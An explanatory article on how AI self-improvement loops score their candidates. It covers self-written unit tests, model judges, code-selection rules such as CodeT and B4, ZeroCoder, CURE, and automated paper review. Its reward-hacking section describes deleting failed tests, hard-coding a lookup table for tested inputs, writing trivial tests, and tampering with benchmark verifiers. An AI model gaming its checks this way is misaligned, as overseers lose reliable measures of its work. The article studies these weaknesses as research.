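# Self-written tests and model judges as scores in self-improvement loops

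## What does a self-improvement loop use as its score?

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes a change, scores it, and keeps or learns from what scores well. It may change a program, a prompt, a research paper, the design of an agent (a language model that can run tools and edit files), or the numerical weights of the model itself. Each proposed version is called a candidate. Because the loop selects candidates by score, it gets better at whatever the score measures, which helps its builders only to the extent that the score matches what they wanted.

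Some loops take their score from an external verifier, a check of success that the system did not write and cannot influence, such as a reference test suite, a proof checker, or a real-world measurement. Other loops have no such verifier, so the system grades itself using tests it wrote or scores from a language model.

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a date parser, a function that turns the dates people type into one standard form (year, month, day). Nobody supplies any tests, so the agent writes four. "2024-03-05" should come back unchanged, "5 March 2024" should give the same date, "03/04/2024" should give 4 March, and "30 February 2024" should produce an error. The agent's first version passes only the first two tests, so its score is two out of four. The agent reads the failures and proposes a second version, which scores four out of four, so the agent keeps it. It can stop there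 or repeat the cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting.

Each of the four checks is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs a function on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected answer. The score is typically the share of tests that pass, or a single pass or fail for the whole set.

Now suppose the dates come from an office in London, where 03/04/2024 means 3 April. The agent assumed the American order in both the code and the test, so they agree but are both wrong. The second version's perfect score is a false pass, the acceptance of a wrong candidate. The same test also causes a false fail, the rejection of a right candidate. A parser that read the day first would score three out of four, and the loop would discard it in favour of the second version.

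Writing a good check is in one respect harder than doing the task. A solver needs only one valid solution, but a verifier has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *VerifierBench*). One of the paper's tasks, set in a simulated bank, was to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up of the customer's dispute history, so the checker failed correct solutions that used the look-up. The model's own trial runs didn't include it either, so they could not reveal the mistake.

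### Model judges and Self-Refine

Unit tests only work on output that can be run, so essays and plans are usually scored by a model judge instead. A model judge is a language model that receives the task and the output, often with a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and returns a grade, a preference between two outputs, or written comments. Systems that write whole research papers use a model judge as a model reviewer.

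Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of a loop in which one language model writes, criticises and revises, with no other source of feedback. For the date parser, the model would first write the function. A second prompt would give the function back to the same model and request criticism, which might be that the code ignores two-digit years. A third prompt would supply the function and the criticism and request a revision, which would then go back for more criticism. The model's weights stay fixed, and the loop doesn't require anyone to provide labelled examples or run the code.

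A model that rereads its output can catch slips it missed while writing. Rereading is less obviously useful against a mistaken belief, since the critic has the same weights as the writer and may well share its assumption about date order. Self-Refine and related methods assume that a model can reliably judge the quality of its own output, as Park and Choi (2026) point out in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*

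### Where selection acts

The lightest use of a score is to choose among samples. A system generates several answers to one request and returns the one with the highest score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, describe a version with two candidates. The agent drafts a response, a model-based verifier names its weakest point, and the agent makes one repair. The user receives the revision only if

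*r*(revision) > *r*(draft) + ε,

where *r* is the verifier's score and ε is a margin of zero or more. In a tie the draft stands. If choosing an answer were all the score did, a wrong score would cost one bad answer. In this system, though, the same comparison also controls whether a lesson from the repair may enter the agent's memory, so a mistaken verdict can affect later tasks.

Selection can also act on the prompt or on the agent's design. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes pipelines in which an optimiser rewrites prompts to raise a score, and the score comes from a model judge. There the candidate is a set of instructions, and whichever prompt wins will shape every output that follows. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a general notation for such changes. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), where Γ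 is the architecture (the order in which components run and pass work to each other), ψ stands for the underlying models, C for their context, including prompts and memory, and W for their tools. One step of self-improvement is then

*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′,

in which τ is the record of what the agent did, *r* is the feedback on it, and Π′ is the new system. Any of the four parts may differ between Π and Π′. One of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own Python code and keeps an archive of all its earlier versions. It chooses which versions to build on partly by their scores on coding benchmarks and partly by their novelty. Those benchmark scores are external feedback, but nothing in the notation requires that: *r* can equally be the system's opinion of itself.

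A score has its deepest effect when it is used to change the model's weights. In the usual reinforcement learning setup for language models, as Barber and Denain describe it in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the successful strategies. The grader may be a unit test, a language model with a rubric, or the model being trained. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method covered in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the model judges its own answers, and a training procedure called direct preference optimisation makes the answers it preferred more likely. According to the survey, later updates may amplify a verifier's bias. Such an error is also harder to remove from the weights than from a prompt, which someone could read and edit.

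### Reward hacking

The date parser could have reached a perfect score in other ways. It could have looked up the four tested strings in a table of expected answers and failed on any other string. Or the agent could have kept its first version and deleted the two tests that version failed, for a score of two out of two. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score stands for. The term does not imply an intent to cheat, because a loop that tries many candidates and keeps the highest scorer can arrive at the lookup table without one.

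Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) later defined reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition uses two reward functions, the true one and an imperfect proxy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is very demanding. If every possible way of behaving is allowed, including randomised ones, it holds only when one of the two functions is constant, meaning that it rewards everything equally.

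Builders tend to use "reward hacking" more loosely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, applies the term whenever an agent gets a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. Real performance does not have to fall, so an agent that replaces an empty function with the lookup table has hacked the score even though it made nothing worse. The study treats reward hacking as closely related to specification gaming, a broader term for meeting an objective as literally stated without achieving its intended outcome.

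*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that unit tests and model judges are both proxies because they compress what they evaluate. An evaluator reduces something with many relevant features to a single number or a pass, so quite different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a general parser and a lookup table that each pass four out of four tests get the same score.

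### Five sources of a score

Some scores allow more of these errors than others, depending mostly on who or what wrote the check, whether the system can read it, whether the system can alter it, and whether it uses anything besides what the system has written.

| Source of the score | Who wrote the check? | Can the system see it? | Can the system change it? | Does it touch anything outside the system's own text? |
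|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden external tests | People, or a different system | No | No, provided the tests run where the system cannot write | Yes: the code runs, and someone else set the expected answers |
| Visible external tests | People, or a different system | Yes | Only if the test files are open to editing | Yes: the code runs, and someone else set the expected answers |
| Self-written tests | The system, or another copy of the same model | Yes | Yes, unless the builders freeze them | In part: the code runs, but the expected answers are the system's own |
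| Judge from another model | Builders usually write the instructions; the other model forms the verdict | Often in part, through grades and comments | Usually not, though the system controls the text that the judge reads | No, unless the judge has tools to check facts for itself |
| Judge from the same model | Builders usually write the instructions; the system's own model forms the verdict | Largely: the system can put the same question to itself | Yes, where the loop trains the weights that writer and judge share | No, unless the judge has tools to check facts for itself |

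A check can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, a system may be able to tamper with a check that someone else wrote. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official verifiers of three well-known agent benchmarks ran their tests inside a container (an isolated software environment) that the agent or its code could modify, and then relied on the output. A test can also be only partly hidden, because a system that receives an exact score after every attempt can gradually fit itself to a test it has never read. For that reason, *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden audit that returns only "accept" or "reject".

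Guo and colleagues also distinguish self-written tests from the older account of reward hacking, in which an optimiser exploits a fixed measure. When an agent edits both its code and its tests, the measure changes too. The agent can then pass with the same score because the code improved, because the tests now sample easier cases, or because the code and tests share a mistake.

The last column is the hardest to judge from the outside. Park and Choi call a judge "in-band" if it uses only what the agent has put into the session, and "out-of-band" if it gathers evidence elsewhere, for example from a database or a website's traffic records. An in-band judge is enough when the session contains the evidence, for example when checking whether a program compiled. But if an agent writes that it has cancelled a booking, the judge has to check the booking database, because, as Zhang and colleagues note,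 an agent can write that without cancelling anything.

There is a mathematical version of this point. Take any rule that accepts or rejects candidates using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be its probability of a false fail and β its probability of a false pass, where a "wrong" candidate is one that performs worse than the version it would replace. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

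Here P₊ is the distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is sound, and P₋ is its distribution when the candidate has got worse. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the evidence looks the same in both cases, to 1, when the evidence always distinguishes them. At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one must be 40% or higher. If the only evidence about the date parser is that it passes all four tests, and it would pass them whether it had improved or got worse for the London office, the distance is 0 and no interpretation of the results can tell the two cases apart. Guo and colleagues note that the bound is conditional. Self-produced evidence can still be informative; for example, a parser that crashes on every input will fail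 its own tests.

### Why builders do without an external verifier

What a self-improvement loop uses as its score depends partly on money. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people who build or buy training tasks for language models. Several said one task, including its grader, costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, a thousand tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The first version of a grader also seldom holds up, and one founder described "many many iterations" to check it against reward hacking.

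Expert review adds cost and still leaves faults. Zhang and colleagues describe a review of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in software projects. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% of the total. The benchmark's maintained subset of 500 tasks came from the remainder, and a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong code. Correct tests are hard to write partly because a task description rarely states everything a correct solution must do. For example, an agent that issues a refund may also have to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, but those requirements are in company policy, and the test writer has to know to look there.

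Guo and colleagues observe that a person cannot rewrite a complete specification after every edit an agent makes. A fast loop makes this problem worse, so builders are drawn to letting the agent maintain its own tests. The alternative is to keep a task without a verifier out of the loop until somebody has written one.

More money does not solve the problem for open-ended work. Xu and colleagues note that such tasks rarely come with reference answers or runnable tests, so the agent must judge correctness, coverage, relevance and style from the stated requirements alone. New research is the extreme case, because nobody can write a reference test for an answer that nobody has yet, and an experiment or a human referee may give a verdict long after the loop has had to choose its next candidate. Ordinary programming has a milder form of this problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many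 solutions to a coding task will probably pass its unit tests, though some make better engineering trade-offs. If they all pass, the test results give the loop no basis for choosing the better ones.

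## How does a system score code with tests it wrote itself?

When a program fails a self-written test, either the program or the test may be wrong. Several methods reduce this ambiguity by sampling many solutions and many tests from the same model and checking which agree.

The model first writes several solutions to a task, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. It then writes several tests from the same task description, usually without seeing the solutions. The system runs every solution on every test and records the results in a matrix with one row per solution and one column per test, where 1 means pass and 0 means fail. A selection rule then picks a solution using only this matrix.

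The matrix can be large. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) runs one of these methods as a baseline and generates up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems are longer and tests take more compute to generate, the limit is 100.

Suppose the model writes five solutions and four tests for the London office's date parser. Solutions A, B and C read 03/04/2024 in the American order, with the month first. D and E put the day first, as the office does. Two of the four tests also assume the American order.

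| Solution | "5 March 2024" is 5 March | "01/02/2024" is 1 February | "03/04/2024" is 4 March | "05/06/2024" is 6 May | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (month first) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B (month first) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C (month first) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D (day first) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E (day first) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### MaxPass, CodeT and B4

The simplest selection rule, MaxPass, picks the solution that passes the most tests. In this example, it picks A, B or C, so the office gets a parser that misreads its dates.

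The rule in *CodeT* (2022) also counts agreement between solutions. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass.

A, B and C score 3 × 3 = 9, while D and E score 2 × 2 = 4, so CodeT also picks the wrong group.

Counting agreement helps when wrong solutions fail in different ways. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four solutions and five tests for a function that adds two numbers. Two of the tests are wrong. Both right solutions pass the same three tests, one wrong solution passes four, and the other passes two. MaxPass picks the solution that passes the most tests, which here is a wrong one. CodeT multiplies the number of solutions that pass the same tests by the number of tests they pass. It picks the right pair, which scores 2 × 3 = 6 against 1 × 4 = 4 for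 the nearest rival.

The rule that Chen and colleagues propose, B4, replaces CodeT's multiplication with a probability calculation. It supposes in turn that each group is the right one. B4 assumes that a right solution passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so under each supposition the right tests are exactly those that the group passes. The rule then calculates how plausible the rest of the matrix would be:

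score = B(*n*₁ + 1, *m*₁ − *n*₁ + 1) × B(*n*₀ + 1, *m*₀ − *n*₀ + *u*) × B(*s* + *v*, *N* − *s* + 1) × B(*t* + *v*, *M* − *t* + 1).

*N* and *M* are the total numbers of solutions and tests, *s* is the number of solutions in the group, and *t* is the number of tests they pass. The solutions outside the group make *m*₁ runs on those *t* tests and pass *n*₁ of them. On the remaining tests they make *m*₀ runs and pass *n*₀. B is the Beta function,

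B(*a*, *b*) = ∫₀¹ *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1) d*x*,

which in effect averages the probability of such counts over all the pass rates that could have produced them. The builder chooses *u* and *v*. A large *u* expresses the belief that wrong solutions rarely pass wrong tests, and a large *v* favours bigger groups. The belief behind *u* has some support: Chen and colleagues measured how often wrong solutions passed wrong tests for five code models on HumanEval, and for most problems the rate was close to zero.

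For the date parser, with *u* and *v* both at 10 as in the paper's example, A, B and C score 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and D and E score 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. B4 therefore scores the wrong group about 3,900 times higher than the right one, while CodeT scored them 9 to 4. If D and E were wrongly rejected, A, B and C would have passed both wrong tests, six passes in six runs, which a *u* of 10 makes very unlikely. Setting *u* and *v* to 1 removes the preferences they build into the score, but the wrong group still leads by nearly 5 to 1.

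### When agreement misleads

*CodeT* assumes that the solutions and tests are independent samples from the model, and that wrong solutions vary so much that two of them rarely agree by chance. The second assumption fails for the date parsers. A, B and C agree because the task description didn't specify the date order, and the model tends to assume the same order when it writes code and when it writes tests.

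No rule that uses only the matrix can fix this. If the office were in New York, A, B and C would be right, but the matrix would be the same. As with Guo and colleagues' bound, the same evidence fits both cases.

Sampling more solutions can make a wrong choice more likely. If the model wrote 500 parsers in the same proportions, CodeT's scores would be 300 × 3 = 900 and 200 × 2 = 400, so it would make the same mistake by a much wider margin. Chen and colleagues prove that when solutions' errors are independent, CodeT's chance of error goes to 0 as the number of solutions grows if right solutions are common enough, and to 1 if they are too rare. MaxPass gets more accurate with more right tests but less accurate with more wrong solutions, because one of them eventually passes enough tests by luck.

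Correct solutions and correct tests can both be scarce. Chen and colleagues based their simulations on rates from CodeGen, an older code model that got about 20% of its solutions and 30% of its tests right on HumanEval. B4 helps most under conditions like these. On real models, its relative improvement over the strongest simple rule was up to 12% on average and up to 50% in the hardest settings, where few solutions were correct.

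*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) tested whether a more exact calculation would improve B4's choices. As a shortcut, B4 gives all the solutions in a group the same verdict. Cai derived the exact probability, within B4's model, that each solution is right, and compared the resulting choices with B4's on stored matrices. At B4's default settings, the exact calculation changed none of 2,421 choices in one archive and none of 4,035 in another. Across 80 other combinations of settings, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices in the second archive. Expected success rose in four of those cases and fell in five.

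Better arithmetic on the same matrix therefore helps little, at least for B4, so a builder who wants better choices has to change the prior settings or the evidence. Cai mentions a system, BACE, that changes the evidence by anchoring its code and tests to a few fixed, public examples of inputs and outputs. For the date parser, one such example from the office would be enough, because A, B and C would all fail a test in which 03/04/2024 is 3 April.

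*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's agreement rule to filter the tests, discarding generated tests that fall outside the consensus. This removes wrong tests when the consensus is right, but for the date parser it would discard the only test with the London order.

### What a pass is worth

Selection rules compare candidates with one another. A loop also has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to keep, which depends on how likely a passing program is to be correct. By Bayes' theorem,

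P(correct | pass) = *p*(1 − α) / [*p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)β].

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of candidates that are correct before testing. As before, α is the false-fail rate and β is the false-pass rate, but "wrong" now just means incorrect.

Suppose the tests fail 10% of correct programs and pass 20% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, a program that passes is correct with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If one candidate in ten is correct, the probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%, even though the tests' error rates haven't changed. This probability usually falls as a loop moves on to harder tasks, because a smaller share of candidates is correct.

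When few candidates are correct, false passes do more damage than false fails. In the one-in-ten case, cutting the false-pass rate from 20% to 5% would raise the probability that a passing program is correct to 67%, while eliminating false fails would raise it only to 36%. The formula treats β as fixed, but that assumption becomes doubtful once a loop starts selecting programs because they pass.

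Some papers use "false-pass rate" or "false-positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong. This share is 1 minus the result of the formula, and it can be very different from the share of wrong programs that pass. In the one-in-ten case, 67% of passing programs are wrong, although the tests pass only 20% of wrong programs.

False passes matter especially in a loop that stops at the first pass. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. For programming tasks, a language model writes unit tests and then a solution. If the solution fails, the system prompts a model for advice about what went wrong and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The system usually keeps no more than three pieces of this advice, and it stops when its evaluator accepts a solution. A false pass therefore ends the loop with a wrong program as the answer, whereas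 a false fail leads to another attempt, which may or may not spoil a program that was already right.

Reflexion solved 91% of the HumanEval problems with a single submitted answer, against 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. Shinn and colleagues note that some earlier debugging methods had used the benchmark's own tests while searching for a solution, so their results did not count as single-answer scores. Reflexion avoided that problem by writing its own tests, but this made it depend on the model's ability to evaluate itself. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

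### Measuring tests with deliberate bugs

To estimate a false-pass rate, a builder needs wrong programs to run the tests on. Mutation testing makes them on purpose. A tool takes a program and produces many copies, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. These copies are called mutants. A test detects (or "kills") a mutant if the mutant fails it. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, define the mutation score of a test suite as

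(mutants that fail the tests / all mutants) × 100.

The date parser might reject a month if "month > 12". A mutant could change this to "month >= 12", which would wrongly reject December. The test "2024-12-05" detects the mutant, but "2024-03-05" does not, even though it runs the same line, so line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is a weaker measure of test quality. Bruches and colleagues cite an industrial study at Meta in which engineers accepted many generated tests that added no line coverage but substantially improved the mutation score.

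However, mutation testing treats the original program as correct. If a program meant for users in London reads dates in the American order, tests that assume that order will still detect its mutants. A mutant that swapped the day and the month would fix the error, but the tests would get credit for rejecting it.

### ZeroCoder

The methods so far don't update the model's weights themselves, though a builder could later train the model on the selected code. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the pass/fail matrix to train the model. Depending on the prompt, one language model acts as a coder that writes solutions or a tester that writes unit tests. For each training problem, it produces eight samples in each role. The system runs the solutions on the tests, and a selector such as MaxPass, CodeT or B4 picks a group of solutions. Training then alternates between the two roles from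 step to step.

The coder's reward is 1 for each solution in the selected group and 0 for every other solution. With the date parsers above, A, B and C would receive 1 and D and E would receive 0, so training would make the American reading more common.

The tester's reward has three parts:

*r* = *r*(agreement) + λ × *r*(mutation) + *r*(format).

The system calculates it by drawing one solution at random from the selected group. The agreement term is 1 if that solution passes the test and 0 if it fails. The mutation term is the share of the solution's mutants that fail the test. The format term is −1 for a test that cannot run and 0 otherwise. The weight λ rises smoothly from 1 to 1.5 during training. The tester therefore learns mainly to agree with the selected code early on, and later it gets more credit for catching faults.

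Fan and colleagues added the mutation term because trivial tests such as "assert True", which every program passes, earn the full agreement reward. Without the term, such a test would score as well as any useful test. With it, "assert True" still earns 1, but a test that the selected solution passes and half of that solution's mutants fail earns 1.5 at the start of training and 1.75 at the end.

The formula can also reward wrong tests. A test that every program fails gets no agreement reward, but it detects all the mutants, so the formula as printed in the paper gives it between 1 and 1.5, at least as much as "assert True". With the selector that produced the best coder on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, the mutation score of the model's tests on LiveCodeBench rose from 6.2 to 20.1, but the share of correct tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. Part of the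 rise in mutation score may come from wrong tests, because mutants fail those too.

Before training, the system removes problems whose matrix has a rank below 2, meaning fewer than two linearly independent rows. If all the solutions pass the same tests, the rank is at most 1 and every solution gets the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. The filter kept between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 training problems, depending on the model. It detects whether solutions pass different tests, but not whether they are correct. The date-parser matrix has rank 2, so that problem would stay in the training set.

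In one example from Fan and colleagues' paper, training improved both the model's code and its tests, as they had hoped. The task was to group consecutive duplicates in a list. Before training, the model wrote two easy tests and code that crashed. After training, it wrote working code that handled an empty list, and its tests included that case.

Fan and colleagues measured the results on four coding benchmarks, using official tests that played no part in the reward. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct:

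| Training | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Coder only, with one fixed set of self-written tests | 31.1 |
| Coder only, with new self-written tests during training | 32.9 |
| Coder and tester, no labelled problems | 35.1 to 39.8, depending on the selector |
| Coder and tester, ten labelled problems and an adjusted selector | 42.2 |
| The same, without the mutation term | 35.3 |
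| Coder and tester, reference solutions and tests for every problem | 43.2 |

Training the coder against an untrained tester made the model worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests stayed weak while the coder improved, so they stopped separating correct programs from plausible wrong ones. The reward rule may also have contributed. In the coder-only runs, a solution had to pass every test, so one wrong test could leave every correct solution without a reward. On MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, 69.1% of the untrained model's tests were correct. If errors were independent, all five tests in a set would be correct only about 16% of the time.

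The 39.8 is the best of four results. The other three selectors scored 35.1, 36.3 and 36.3, and a builder with no labelled problems couldn't know in advance which selector to use. Fan and colleagues also repeated the 39.8 run with ten labelled problems as an additional source of rewards, and the score fell to 37.1. Correct extra information shouldn't normally lower the score, so differences of two or three points may be ordinary variation between runs.

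The average also gives a lot of weight to small sets of problems. One of its six equally weighted parts consists of 60 introductory problems. The best version solved 75% of these, up from 60%, and those nine additional problems account for a third of the average's gain from 34.7 to 42.2.

### Selector drift

A selector that works at the start of training may work less well later, a problem Fan and colleagues call selector drift. At several points during training, they measured what share of the selected solutions to 300 training problems failed the official tests. With a fixed selector, this share fluctuated and sometimes increased. MaxPass needs enough correct tests, CodeT needs correct solutions to be common, and B4's settings reflect particular assumptions about both. A fixed selector doesn't adjust as training changes how reliable the model's code and tests are.

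The remedy, Dynamic B4, adjusts *u* and *v* before every training step. It uses ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and reference tests. The current model writes solutions and tests for these problems, and B4 selects solutions under 80 combinations of *u* and *v*. The system keeps the combination whose selected solutions most often pass the reference tests. The adjustment takes only 2% of each step's time, compared with 83% for running the solutions and the mutants.

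The ten problems also supply ordinary training rewards, which could explain the improvement. To check, Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same ten problems for rewards only. These selectors scored between 35.0 and 37.4, compared with 42.2 for Dynamic B4. With ten problems, the number solved can take only eleven values, so many of the 80 combinations probably tie, but using 50 or 100 problems made little difference.

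The adjusted selector still needed good tests. When Fan and colleagues removed the mutation term, the score dropped from 42.2 to 35.3, almost back to where it was before training. The same change lowered the scores of the two smaller models less, from 21.1 to 19.2 and from 35.8 to 33.3.

### CURE and Code-A1

Other systems train a coder and a tester together but rely on more outside information than their descriptions may suggest. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, CURE, as working without ground-truth code. CURE uses no reference solutions, but every training problem comes with ground-truth tests, which are trusted tests from outside the system. A solution's reward is the number of these tests it passes, so the generated tests don't directly affect the coder's reward.

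CURE also uses the ground-truth tests to reward generated tests. A solution counts as right if it passes all the ground-truth tests and as wrong otherwise. If every right solution passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong solutions that fail it. Otherwise, the reward is minus the number of wrong solutions that pass it. As long as the sample contains a right solution, "assert True" and "assert False" both earn zero, which closes the gap in ZeroCoder's formula but requires a trusted way to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

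This reward comes from a condition for when MaxPass works. Let *q* be the share of generated tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes a right test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. As the number of tests grows, the probability that a right solution outscores a wrong one approaches 1 if and only if

μ = *q*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)*b* > 0.

μ is the right solution's average lead per test. With the rates that Chen and colleagues took from CodeGen (*q* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1), μ is 0.11, so MaxPass can work even though most of the tests are wrong. For the date parsers, half the tests are right, and the month-first solutions pass one of the two right tests and both wrong ones. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, so more tests of the same kind would only entrench the wrong choice. What matters most is whether the wrong tests and the wrong solutions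 are wrong in the same way.

CURE's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved code accuracy by 5.3% over the models they started from, and by 9.0% when the generated tests were also used to choose the final answer from several solutions.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests, with opposing rewards. The code model's reward rises as its programs pass more tests. Half of the test model's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid, and half on how often the code fails them. If one model did both jobs and could see the code while writing the tests, it could write trivial tests and be rewarded for passing them. Using separate models addresses this problem, so Code-A1 lets the test model read each program and target its particular weaknesses. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, removing this access lowered the code model's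 HumanEval+ score from 72.7% to 68.7%.

Rewarding a model for making code fail could easily lead it to write wrong tests, so Code-A1 runs each generated test on a reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat earlier ones. If a test's expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output, so the test model chooses the inputs but the reference solution determines every expected answer. The training set has 9,688 problems, each with a reference solution. Before this training, the test model also appears to be fine-tuned to imitate existing test suites.

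With that support, the generated tests could find errors that the existing tests missed. In one problem, the code had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. An early program passed all the existing tests, although it could list the same set twice. The trained test model exposed the fault by writing inputs with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

The overall advantage over training on the existing tests was small. Average coding scores were 56.95 against 56.23 for the smallest model and 70.72 against 70.37 for the largest, with seven billion parameters. The paper calls the existing tests human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, whose title describes it as a synthetic dataset, so people may not have written them.

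All of these systems start from problem statements that they did not write. Beyond those, they use the following outside information:

| Training method | What decides the code's reward | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder, fixed selector | Whether the selector picks the solution | None about which solutions or tests are right |
| ZeroCoder, Dynamic B4 | The same, plus reference tests on ten problems | Reference solutions and tests for ten problems |
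| CURE | Ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests for every training problem, but no reference solutions |
| Code-A1 | Generated tests, after a check against the reference solution | A reference solution for each of 9,688 problems, and apparently existing tests for the initial fine-tuning |

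## How does a language model grade a paper, and how accurate is it?

A system that writes research papers usually gets its score from a model reviewer. One well-documented example is the Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist, which takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished manuscript. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both and measures how often the reviewer agrees with real conference decisions.

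### From manuscript to grade

The Automated Reviewer is a set of prompts for o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. The main prompt presents the task as reviewing a submission to a prestigious venue. It includes the paper's text and uses the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, as a rubric. The model then fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. On the same form, it scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, rates its own confidence, and makes a preliminary decision to accept or reject.

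The model writes the overall score, such as "4" or "6", the same way it writes any other word, based on the paper, the instructions and what it has already written. It doesn't use a formula to calculate that score from the others. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the score, but the score doesn't have to follow from them.

The model can score the same paper differently on a second run because it picks its words partly at random. The Automated Reviewer therefore reviews each paper five times with identical prompts. The same model then reads all five reviews in the role of area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. It looks for consensus and writes one merged review with a final decision. Merging reduces random variation between runs, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, as with the date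 parsers that shared a wrong date order.

### Where The AI Scientist uses model grades

The AI Scientist proposes research ideas, searches a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the experiments. One version modifies a working program that people supply, while the more autonomous version writes its own code and explores variations in a tree search. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its code, results and figures, and the system adds nodes by repairing or refining earlier ones. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components to see what each contributes. The system then writes the paper from its notes and figures, and the Automated Reviewer grades it.

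Other model judges act before that last step:

| What a model judges | How the system uses the verdict |
|---|---|
| Each new idea, for interest, novelty and feasibility, from 1 to 10 (version with supplied code) | It stores the scores with the idea; the same system proposes and scores it |
| The figures from an experiment | If the judge finds a fault, such as a missing legend, the system marks the experiment as faulty and may try to repair it |
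| Working experiments, by their results, training behaviour and figures | It chooses which experiment to develop next |
| All the end points of a stage | It starts the next stage from the most promising one |
| The finished paper (Automated Reviewer) | Lu and colleagues compare versions of the system; the search does not use the grade |

Other model grades therefore steer the search, but the Automated Reviewer's grade does not. The accuracy figures below apply only to the Automated Reviewer, not to the judges that choose between experiments.

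Lu and colleagues use the reviewer to measure progress. Papers written with more recently released models received higher grades, and release date accounted for about half the variation (R² = 0.517). Grades also rose when the search ran more experiments. Both findings depend on the reviewer grading machine-written papers as accurately as it graded the human-written ones in its validation. The second also rests on few papers, since each point averages 30 grades, five for each of six papers. If a builder kept whichever version of the system scored best, the grade would become the score in a slower self-improvement loop in which a person selects the versions.

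### Agreement with conference decisions

Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and some of these papers and their outcomes might have been in o4-mini's training data. A second set came from 2025, after the training data ended.

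Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects).

On the older papers, the reviewer accepted 83% of those ICLR had accepted and rejected 55% of those ICLR had rejected. These two rates average 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss or a rule that rejects everything.

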